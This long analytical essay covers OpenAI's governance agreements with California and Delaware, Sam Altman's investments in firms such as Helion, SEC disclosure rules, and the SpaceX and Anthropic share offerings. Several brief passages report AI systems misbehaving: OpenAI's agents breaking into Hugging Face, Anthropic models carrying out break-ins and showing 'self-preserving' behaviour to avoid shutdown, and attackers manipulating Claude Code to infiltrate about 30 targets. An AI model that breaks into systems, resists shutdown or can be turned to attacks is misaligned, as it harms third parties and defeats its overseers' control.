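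If OpenAI's staff skipped a safety check before a release, the Safety and Security Committee could insist on the check or stop the release, but only if someone told it. No one would have to tell Bonta or Jennings. This might come up at a quarterly meeting, because OpenAI promised California "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission", but that phrase is vague enough that the company could avoid mentioning the skipped check.

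The arrangement also solves only part of the problem that OpenAI's directors complained of in 2023. The committee's chair receives the same information as the corporation's directors, so if executives give those directors a false account of the safety processes, as Helen Toner said Altman did, the chair may well get it too. Having its own staff would help the committee check what it hears, because its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee had any staff.

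The terms on conflicts would probably have helped more. A serious conflict policy would have required Altman to tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. But no term requires OpenAI to publish its policy or to report individual conflicts to either state, and the board judges the independence of its own members. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Chairman Bret Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. These ties make it important to know what standard of independence the board applies, though they don't prove that anyone made a bad decision.

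### The Class N shares

The Foundation controls the corporation through a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and also lets it remove them. It would keep these powers even if it sold all the ordinary shares in its 26% stake. The corporation also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell material assets, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, create other shares that vote on directors.

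The Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock. Doing so would presumably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice, but the California agreement doesn't state this explicitly.

Aguilar and Bracy (2026), both members of a coalition that opposed the restructuring, write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Class N stock also gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase the company's articles of incorporation leave undefined. The California agreement describes a slightly different mechanism. The corporation's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and a separate contract gives the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on these issues.

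The directors must ignore shareholders' finances when deciding safety and security issues, but must weigh them in other decisions, so their duty depends on what counts as safety and security. Postponing a release to repeat a failed test clearly counts. It's less clear whether cutting the budget for monitoring does, or choosing a training method that makes a model cheaper but harder to supervise. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Outsiders can't answer such questions, because OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

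Vague wording can cover dangers that nobody foresaw in 2025, which a precise list would leave out, and a determined committee could read the phrase broadly. But the people who would have to insist on that reading are mostly the same people who run the business. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. According to the critical *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), the appointment met the one-year deadline with about six weeks to spare and left nine of 11 directors on both boards. Shareholders and courts are unlikely to constrain them much either. Obsolete reported that legal scholars could not find any case enforcing a Delaware corporation's public benefit purpose.

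When the states announced the deal, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That now looks too strong, because the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said it had met no pushback. However, he gave few details about when and why the committee acted, so it's hard to tell whether it stopped a dangerous release or only wanted more time to review.

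### The request to reopen the California deal

On May 6, 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to look at his agreement again. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), as the coalition calls itself, argued that the evidence at trial raised three concerns:

- OpenAI's leaders had judged its governance structure by what they personally stood to gain.
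- OpenAI might not have accounted for all the nonprofit's assets, and some might have enriched investors instead.
- Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives raised doubts about whether Microsoft had chosen OpenAI's board.

It asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and for a review of whether the Foundation's governance guarded against conflicts and provided independent oversight.

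The coalition's call to revisit the agreement has a legal basis. Bonta reserved all his rights and agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out no material fact. That condition comes close to a duty to disclose leadership conflicts, though only for the period of the review. If OpenAI concealed an important conflict in 2025, Bonta could argue that his promise no longer binds him. One coalition leader said the trial evidence suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts, but the coalition's announcement didn't identify any. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't support the coalition leader's claim.

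The evidence supporting the request for a valuation is mixed. Aguilar and Bracy say that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. But Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, and Jennings said that fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of her three priorities.

Neither OpenAI nor Bonta appears to have answered the letter publicly. The closest OpenAI has come is a letter it sent Bonta a year earlier, in May 2025, in response to a previous petition from California groups. OpenAI (2025) said in that letter that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". According to Obsolete, it also complained that its critics' arguments echoed those of competitors who would profit from its downfall. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that Bonta's office had confirmed an "ongoing investigation into OpenAI"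 when the coalition requested public records. They didn't say what the office was investigating.

### Whether the states have used their rights

There is no public sign that either state has enforced its agreement, and nothing about the regular meetings is public. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no event that would have required 21 days' notice, and OpenAI had not yet published its first annual mission report, which was due that autumn.

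After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, both states issued subpoenas. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported Delaware's in November. California sued later that month, naming both the Foundation and the corporation as defendants. Its two claims rest on unfair-competition and public nuisance law, according to *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The agreement provides for no penalties, so one attraction of unfair-competition law is its penalty of $2,500 per violation.

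In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with his office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's use of subpoenas doesn't prove that the meetings failed, because a subpoena can compel documents that no company would volunteer at a meeting. But if his account is right, OpenAI's promise of timely information has had little effect.

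### What charity law can and can't do

The agreements give a committee that must ignore profit the power to stop a release, which a disclosure rule can't do. The committee can use that power without anyone having to prove that investors lost money or that a lapse was material. Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which describes the outcome as contrary to the charity's mission, calls it a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan. A working committee of this kind would do more to prevent an accident than a truthful filing six weeks afterwards.

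The arrangement is a poor source of information for the public authorities, though. In 2025, when OpenAI badly needed their cooperation, Bonta and Jennings could have asked for prompt notice of serious safety failures. They have less leverage now that the restructuring is complete, although OpenAI would have to notify them of a share offering that weakened the Class N rights, which would give them another chance to ask.

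The larger limitation is that the agreements depend on OpenAI having started as a charity. Its competitors Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have no charity controlling their boards, so no attorney general could demand the same terms from them on this basis. Founders of future AI companies are also unlikely to start with a charity, because doing so could lead to more than a year of negotiations.

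## Altman's outside investments and OpenAI's share offering

If OpenAI sells shares to the public, it will have to describe some of its dealings with companies that Sam Altman partly owns. Its agreements with California and Delaware don't require this disclosure, and the company has never published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. In May 2026, a congressional committee and ten state attorneys general pressed for more information about Altman's investments. OpenAI has since postponed the offering, and its draft filing with the SEC is confidential.

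### Helion and Stoke Space

Altman has invested in hundreds of start-ups. Quartz reported in 2024 that The Wall Street Journal had valued his holdings at $2.8 billion or more. Some of these start-ups do business with OpenAI. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, his lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine such companies. Altman's stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*.

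Most of that is Altman's stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the first nuclear fusion power plant and has no revenue yet. Altman testified that he owns roughly a third of Helion, worth about $1.65 billion, according to GeekWire. He sat on its board until March 2026. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement that gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy Helion's electricity in the future.

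Altman later asked for much more, proposing that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation from April 2026. Helion had been valued at $5.4 billion in its previous round. At the new valuation, Altman's own stake would have been worth over $10 billion on paper. Staff who considered the request doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some employees stayed out of a Slack channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. OpenAI declined to invest but agreed to a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035. Helion has cited that contract in talks with other investors.

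The Journal also reported that Altman asked SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating an investment in OpenAI. SoftBank invested, and its chief executive handled the deal personally. SoftBank had a reason to keep Altman happy, but this doesn't show that he offered it anything in return.

Altman owns a stake in the rocket maker Stoke Space through Hydrazine, his family office, but its size isn't public. In the summer of 2025 he proposed that OpenAI buy Stoke or take a controlling share in it, with the aim of building data centers in space. By December, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active, but in 2026 the companies were still discussing a launch agreement. Altman made the original approach himself, and it isn't clear whether he stepped aside later.

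Under oath, Altman confirmed his Helion stake and the 2024 agreement. But the Journal relied on unnamed sources for its reports of the proposed $500 million investment, the request to SoftBank and the approach to Stoke.

### Reddit, Cerebras and the smaller holdings

Altman's stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public in 2024. That May, OpenAI signed a content deal with Reddit, worth $200 million according to GeekWire, which Altman helped negotiate. He testified that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter, that other people were in the room, and that the board was to approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", although recusal normally means not taking part in the negotiations. He had sold the stake by the end of 2025.

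In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of AI chips from Cerebras, according to Boursorama's *OpenAI*, an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report. Altman's $3.2 million stake in Cerebras is unlikely to sway him, since Forbes estimates his fortune at $4 billion. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and one of its directors, Adam D'Angelo, have also invested in Cerebras. ArcaMax reports that the ties came out in Cerebras's SEC filings for its own share offering, and that EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition opposed to OpenAI's restructuring, called them "evidence of self-dealing". OpenAI's investors therefore had to learn about its leaders' interests from a supplier's filings.

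OpenAI has also invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped start. He sits on its board but owns none of it, according to his spokesperson. Molo's list included the payments company Stripe, in which Altman held $633 million, and the anti-aging company Retro Biosciences, in which he held $258 million.

### Taylor's defence

OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* reports that Altman recused himself from the recent discussions about Helion, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* attributes that statement to Taylor.

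The best evidence for Taylor's view is that OpenAI refused the $500 million investment. A board that did whatever Altman wanted would have approved it. The directors who dismissed him in 2023 had complained that they knew too little about his investments, so if Taylor is right, the board has fixed at least that problem.

However, Altman's recusal was only partial. When Molo asked him what it meant in practice, he said that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", so it didn't stop him from proposing a deal or recommending it to the board. The staff who assessed Helion knew that their chief executive wanted the deal and would profit from it, and his absence from the final vote wouldn't have made it much easier for them to object. Taylor's testimony also concerns what Altman told the board. Shareholders and regulators can't check that testimony while the policy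 and the board's decisions stay private.

### The two letters of May 2026

On May 8, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about "potential conflicts of interest involving capital from nonprofit corporations". He said he was concerned that executives might use charitable money to inflate the value of companies they had a stake in. He cited Helion, and also Brockman's holdings in two start-ups that Altman had backed and in Altman's family fund.

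Comer made two requests, with a deadline of May 22:

- A briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer, general counsel or another officer who oversees the audit committee that the board created to review conflicts.
- All documents since 2015 about that audit committee, and every current and past conflict policy for directors and officers.

Comer had not demanded Altman's testimony, although The Decoder reported that he had. His letter was a request, not a subpoena, so OpenAI faced no immediate penalty for declining. If OpenAI complied, it would give the committee the policy that investors haven't seen.

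On May 12, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. AFP, which saw the letter, lists the signatories' states as Montana, West Virginia, Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska and Oklahoma. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* names the same ten. Some press reports count six signatories, a figure that goes back to the Journal, which named only six. The Montana Attorney General's *Attorney General Knudsen asks SEC to strictly scrutinize OpenAI’s filings*, from the office that led the effort, gives the total as ten but leaves out Arkansas.

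They asked the SEC to make sure that OpenAI's filings disclosed four things, which Legal Newsline's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* sets out:

- All of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in future.
- Every transaction in which he sought OpenAI's support for a company he had invested in, and how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it.
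- The circumstances of his dismissal in 2023, including the board's findings about his candor, and what OpenAI has done since to correct the problems.
- The arrangements for managing and disclosing his conflicts after the offering.

Both letters rely heavily on the Journal's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. The letters may also be politically motivated. Comer had supported Musk's work in government, and Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI. But this has little bearing on whether the conflicts exist, because Altman confirmed the largest in court.

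Neither letter seems to have had much public effect. The SEC declined to comment on the attorneys general's request. They were mainly concerned with a document that OpenAI hasn't yet published, so outsiders can't tell whether the SEC is doing what they asked.

### "Forced buyers" and a chief executive without equity

The attorneys general argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). Many pension funds hold index funds, which buy every company in a stock index in proportion to its size. OpenAI is so large that index providers would probably add it soon after it listed, and these pension funds would then own its shares regardless of what their trustees thought of Altman. If OpenAI made up 2% of an index, a pension fund with $10 billion in a fund tracking that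 index would own $200 million of OpenAI.

"Forced" is a little strong, since trustees choose to invest in index funds. A more serious difficulty is that disclosure does less for an investor who has to buy anyway. Such an investor benefits if other people read the filing and the share price falls to reflect the conflicts, or if it can later sue over a false statement. It can't replace the directors, because only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint them, through its Class N shares. The attorneys general wrote that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist", but the SEC mainly checks whether a company has disclosed what the rules require, not whether it is well enough run to go public.

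They also argued that Altman's finances have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance because he owns no direct equity in it. His salary was $66,000 in 2024. Listed companies typically pay their chief executives largely in shares and bar them from taking big stakes in outside ventures, so that the executives get rich only if the shareholders do.

Owning shares in OpenAI would give Altman a reason to care about the company's success in general, but it wouldn't remove his conflict of interest over Helion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI overpays Helion by $300 million. Altman's one-third stake in Helion gains about $100 million, and he bears almost none of OpenAI's loss, since his only known interest in OpenAI is an indirect one through Y Combinator. If he also owned 5% of OpenAI, he would lose $15 million on those shares and still come out about $85 million ahead. To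 remove the conflict, he would have to sell his Helion stake or OpenAI would have to stop dealing with Helion. Equity could also make him less cautious about safety, because every delayed release would then cost him money.

### What a registration statement must reveal

The main rule on leadership conflicts is Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook on the contents of filings. A company must report any transaction it takes part in that exceeds $120,000 and in which a "related person", such as a director or executive, has a direct or indirect material interest. A registration statement must cover such transactions from the last three financial years and the current year, as well as any the company is still considering.

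The Helion power agreement would almost certainly qualify:

1. OpenAI is a party to it.
2. Altman is a related person, as both chief executive and director.
3. The amount is large. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, 50 gigawatts would cost 50,000 × $50 = $2.5 million an hour, so OpenAI would pass $120,000 in about three minutes. OpenAI might object that it has only a right to buy and hasn't bought anything, but Item 404 also covers proposed transactions.
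4. Altman's interest is substantial. The rule excuses an interest that comes only from owning shares in the other company if all the related persons together own less than 10% of it, but he alone owns about a third of Helion.

OpenAI would have to name Altman, explain his interest, and estimate the dollar value of the deal and of his share in it. If OpenAI expected to buy $3 billion of electricity from Helion, his share might come to about $1 billion, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether Helion makes a profit.

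Item 404 also requires a company to describe its policy for reviewing such deals and to identify any recent reportable deal where it didn't follow that policy. Securities law rarely requires companies to report a failure of internal procedure in itself, as it does here. No equivalent item requires a company to list the releases for which it didn't follow its safety policy.

The rule would probably miss much of what the attorneys general wanted to know, though.

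| Dealing | Must OpenAI disclose it under Item 404? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helion power agreement | Almost certainly | Altman owns about a third of Helion |
| Proposed $500 million investment in Helion | Probably not | OpenAI refused it, so no transaction took place |
| SoftBank's investment in Helion | Probably not | OpenAI was not a party |
| Stoke Space | Only if a deal is signed or still under discussion | It also depends on the size of Altman's stake |
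| Cerebras chips | Probably not | If $3.2 million were 10% of Cerebras, the whole company would be worth $32 million; other leaders' stakes could change the answer |
| Merge Labs | Probably not | A board seat alone doesn't count as a material interest |
| Reddit content deal | Uncertain | It depends on the size of Altman's stake at the time, and a filing in 2028 could leave out a deal from 2024 |

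The refused investment is the most revealing item in the table because it shows Altman asking OpenAI to support one of his own holdings. OpenAI might still mention it, since praising its handling of conflicts in a filing while omitting this episode could be a half-truth. SEC staff can also ask for more detail when they review a draft.

Other rules fill some of the gaps. Under Item 407, OpenAI must say which directors are independent and describe the types of relationships the board considered in deciding this, even if they fall outside Item 404. D'Angelo's investment in Cerebras might appear there, although without a dollar figure. Stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies in which one holder controls the election of directors. The Foundation's Class N shares would probably qualify OpenAI for this exemption, so its promise to California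 to keep an independent majority matters more. The risk factors should also cover Altman's conflicts if they make the shares riskier. No specific item requires a company to explain why its board dismissed a chief executive who then came back.

These rules may weaken before OpenAI lists. Atkins has said he wants to lighten companies' disclosure requirements. Members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, by contrast, wrote in Fortune (2026) that they had urged the SEC to make sure OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. Raising the dollar threshold in Item 404 would hardly matter, because contracts for chips and electricity at OpenAI's scale would exceed any plausible threshold. Shortening the period that a registration statement must cover would matter more, since it could exclude older deals such as the one with Reddit.

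Even if OpenAI were listed, it wouldn't have to report these deals quickly. Companies give Item 404 information once a year, in the annual report or the proxy statement they send to shareholders before a vote. If OpenAI signed a contract with Helion in January, investors might not read about Altman's interest until the spring of the following year, unless the contract was important enough to require a Form 8-K.

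### The confidential filing and the postponed offering

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering on June 8, 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), so the public couldn't read the filing. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the filing alongside a long post by Altman arguing that a few companies or governments shouldn't control AI.

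The SEC lets companies submit draft registration statements privately so that its staff can ask for corrections before competitors and investors see them. The company must publish the registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before it begins its roadshow, the series of meetings at which it markets the shares. Investors could have little more than two weeks to study Altman's interests before the roadshow starts. The SEC publishes its correspondence with the company only after its review is over, so investors would learn even later whether its staff had asked about Helion. If OpenAI abandoned the offering, it might never have to publish the drafts.

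In September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because of safety concerns, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). Stan notes that 2027 had been the expected date for months, and that earlier explanations were about readiness and Altman's wish for a $1 trillion valuation. The concern about safety may well be sincere, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, but it can't be the whole reason for a delay that was already likely in June. An awkward consequence of waiting until its safety problems are under control is that OpenAI avoids having to describe them in a public prospectus while they are at their worst.

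Brockman has since said that OpenAI will be ready to list in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

### What private investors were told

OpenAI has continued to sell shares privately despite the delay. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion and another $11 billion in November at $1.25 trillion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. It had originally sought $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion, though CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* puts the valuation sought at $1.5 trillion.

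One of the investors was T. Rowe Price, which manages mutual funds and retirement savings, and OpenAI was also working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and retail investors. Some of the people whom the attorneys general wanted to protect may therefore hold a stake in OpenAI before it publishes a registration statement. US law generally allows a company to sell shares privately to investors who meet certain wealth or income tests without giving them any prescribed document, although the antifraud rule applies to anything the company tells them.

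OpenAI did give investors in its record funding round a document that resembled a prospectus. Mint, relaying a report by CNBC, which had seen the document, describes these risks:

- Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", and OpenAI's business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership.
- OpenAI needs enormous computing resources, so a global chip shortage would hurt it.
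- A regional conflict affecting the chip maker TSMC could cause "severe disruptions".
- OpenAI faced many lawsuits, including one involving Musk's company xAI and several over suicides that ChatGPT had allegedly triggered.

A spokesperson said this was a standard disclosure, unrelated to any prospectus, and that similar language had been in place for years. The risks in CNBC's account come mostly from outside the company. The account doesn't list Altman's holdings or failures of OpenAI's own safety procedures as risks, though the full document may well cover both.

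If OpenAI told these buyers that it depended on securing enough energy and chips, and described its search for suppliers without disclosing that its chief executive owned a third of one of them, the buyers could argue that they had been told a half-truth. The argument would be strong for Helion and weak for Cerebras, where Altman's stake is tiny. But the buyers would first have to learn of the omission, and much of what they now know about Altman's holdings comes from exhibits in a lawsuit that Musk lost.

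## The SpaceX and Anthropic share offerings

While OpenAI postponed its offering, two rivals went ahead. SpaceX, which bought the Grok developer xAI in February 2026, listed its shares on June 12. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed on November 19. Both first had to publish a registration statement, so investors can now see what a frontier developer discloses under existing law. Both companies described events that had already drawn public attention, but no rule specifically required them to explain how well their safety procedures had worked.

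### When a warning about the future misleads

A registration statement must list the main risks of buying the shares. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* notes that these lists also protect the company from liability, since an investor who bought after a warning can't easily complain when the risk materializes. But a warning doesn't protect the company if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility, which is the kind of warning Langevoort objects to.

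The federal appeals court that covers Texas, where SpaceX is based, called this kind of warning "deceit" in 1981. The appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic is based, applied the same idea to Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021. Google had discovered in 2018 that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Google said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data, but the court let the shareholders' suit proceed, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The case suggests that an AI developer could mislead investors by failing to disclose a lapse, even if the lapse hurt nobody.

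Some courts are less strict. In 2015 the appeals court for Kentucky, Ohio and two other states reasoned that risk factors describe what may happen, not what has already happened. But a company faces more legal risk from a share offering than from its later reports. People who buy shares in an offering can sue over a misleading registration statement without proving intent to deceive, and the statutory protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover a company's first offering.

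### What SpaceX disclosed about Grok

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the listing, contains the preliminary prospectus. The table shows which of the prospectus's warnings about AI describe something that has happened, and includes a warning about rockets for comparison.

| Subject | What SpaceX told investors | Past event or possibility |
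|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images | Authorities are investigating allegations that people used its AI products to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualized images of children, and it faces class actions | The investigations and suits are real, but the images appear only as allegations |
| Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode | They carry heightened risks of explicit, deceptive or exploitative content | Possibility |
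| Access to markets | It could lose access to certain markets, "which has occurred in the past" | Past event, without a place or date |
| Irish privacy inquiry | The regulator began examining Grok's use of Europeans' personal data, including children's, in February 2026 | Specific event |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | The agency is asking several companies how they evaluated the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers | Specific event |
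| Technical staff | It has lost new employees to competitors, and further turnover could make it harder to expand the AI business | General, without names or numbers |
| Starship rocket | Several test flights, including the twelfth, led to mishap determinations by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Specific events |

The warning about "Spicy" mode mentions "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". That warning alone could have been misleading, because Grok had already come under scrutiny for producing images of women, and sometimes minors, in revealing clothing. But SpaceX described the investigations in the next paragraph, so a buyer would have difficulty claiming surprise. A plaintiff would have to argue that disclosing an allegation isn't the same as disclosing a fact. That argument would be much stronger if SpaceX's staff had already confirmed the allegations internally.

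SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses by December, partly because of complaints about the images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Accounting rules require companies to do this when a loss is probable and they can reasonably estimate it, so the figure is more informative than a warning that lawsuits "could" be expensive.

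Investors learned much less about safety testing. The risk factor on AI regulation mentions safety evaluations only when it describes what the Federal Trade Commission wants to know. An investor can learn from it who is investigating Grok, but not which safeguard failed or whether anyone tested "Spicy" mode before SpaceX's AI business released it.

The rocket disclosures are more precise, probably because of how the FAA regulates launches. After a mishap, the FAA can keep a rocket grounded until it is satisfied that the cause doesn't threaten public safety. The failure then has an official label and an obvious effect on the business. No US agency has a comparable general power to suspend a chatbot after a failure. Securities law seems fairly good at getting companies to disclose what other authorities have found or done, and much worse at revealing failures that no authority has investigated.

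### Musk's control and his other companies

SpaceX was much more definite about Elon Musk's power over the company. It told investors on the cover of its prospectus that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to SpaceX* (2026) objected that Class B shareholders would elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share existed. Musk's overall majority lets him elect the rest.

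This makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and it said it would use the resulting exemptions from some governance requirements. It must still have an independent audit committee, and Nasdaq requires independent directors to review related-party transactions, but Musk can decide who those directors are.

SpaceX has many such transactions to review. Musk was on both sides when SpaceX bought xAI, at a reported value of $250 billion. xAI had bought his social network, X, the previous year. According to its registration statement, SpaceX also bought $131 million worth of Cybertrucks from Tesla, Musk's car company, at the suggested retail price. That is more than a thousand times the $120,000 threshold for disclosing such deals. SpaceX also has a framework agreement with Tesla about Terafab, a planned chip factory, and it warned investors that Tesla has no obligation to stay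 in the project.

These disclosures describe actual deals and shareholdings, as the rules require. However, an investor can't tell from the price of the Cybertrucks whether SpaceX needed them or would have bought them from a company that Musk didn't run.

SpaceX also gave an example of how Musk's other interests can hurt its shareholders. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, because of alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not yet own. SpaceX warned that something similar could happen again. This is a good risk factor because it tells investors what happened and why it might recur.

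### The objections and the SEC's review

SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the SEC on May 6. According to Accounting Today's *SpaceX financials flagged as concern to SEC*, SOC asked the agency to check SpaceX's financial disclosures, its auditor's independence, and its accounting for deals with xAI and Tesla. Binnie reported for Reuters that SOC also raised Musk's time in the Trump administration as a possible conflict for the regulators reviewing the filing. AFT (2026), a teachers' union, asked the SEC that month to look into whether the offering would comply with full-disclosure rules.

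In *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who manage public pension money, criticized reported plans to require Musk's consent for his removal as chief executive and to send shareholders' claims to mandatory arbitration. The arbitration plan could greatly affect claims over misleading risk factors, because arbitration is usually private and sets no precedent. Much of what the public knows about Sam Altman's investments, by contrast, comes from exhibits in open court. The SEC could still sue SpaceX, but shareholders' claims would probably reveal less to the public in arbitration than in court.

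On June 9, three days before the listing, Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO* (2026) asked the agency to delay the offering, which it did not do.

SOC sent a second letter on June 16, after the shares had begun trading. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC complained SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March. SOC also said the filing left out a post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SpaceX had told investors only that it was continuing to make "changes in personnel" and other organizational changes related to AI.

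SOC is right that this language is too vague to convey what happened, but whether the language was misleading is less clear. SpaceX acknowledged that changes were under way rather than presenting turnover as purely hypothetical, and it could reply that Musk's post was public. SOC also argued that SpaceX should have considered whether xAI's assets had lost value. That argument may be weaker than it looks, because companies under common control generally transfer assets at their existing book value, so SpaceX may never have recorded most of the $250 billion that SOC might want it to reconsider. The argument also concerned xAI's value, not whether the people who left had been responsible for making Grok safe.

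The SEC declined to comment on the letter, and SpaceX didn't immediately respond. However, Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026) report in *Post-mortem* that SEC staff sent SpaceX 56 comments on its filing in the first of four rounds, compared with an average of 22 initial comments in a recent sample of 50 offerings. They found that the comments led to changes in the risk factors, among other things. The SEC published this correspondence on July 13, a month after the listing, so investors in the offering couldn't use it.

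### What Anthropic disclosed about safety

Anthropic (2026) announced a confidential filing on June 1 and made its registration statement public on October 26. It devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Length isn't a good measure of candour, since lawyers can fill pages with remote possibilities, but Anthropic's warnings included several things that had already happened.

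The clearest safety failure described in Anthropic's IPO filing is an attack that the company detected in September 2025. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the filing says a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to infiltrate roughly 30 targets, and succeeded in a few cases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of unintended results of AI autonomy. These presumably include the break-ins by its own models that it disclosed in July 2026. The filing also says that some models have shown "self-preserving" behaviour to avoid being shut down, according to press reports that International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* summarizes.

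These examples probably matter legally. In its summary of risks, Anthropic wrote that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways, including by taking harmful actions". Because some had already done so, the summary alone would have had the same flaw as Alphabet's reports, but a court would probably read it together with the incidents that Anthropic described later in the filing. Anthropic had already published accounts of the 2025 attack and the July break-ins, so for those events the main effect of the registration statement was to make the company legally liable to investors for its account of them.

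Anthropic was more general about its safety decisions. It said it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. It also warned that people might inadvertently disable safeguards such as its monitoring systems. Anthropic could have given both warnings whether or not it had ever released a model it should have held back, so they don't help an investor judge how well it makes these decisions.

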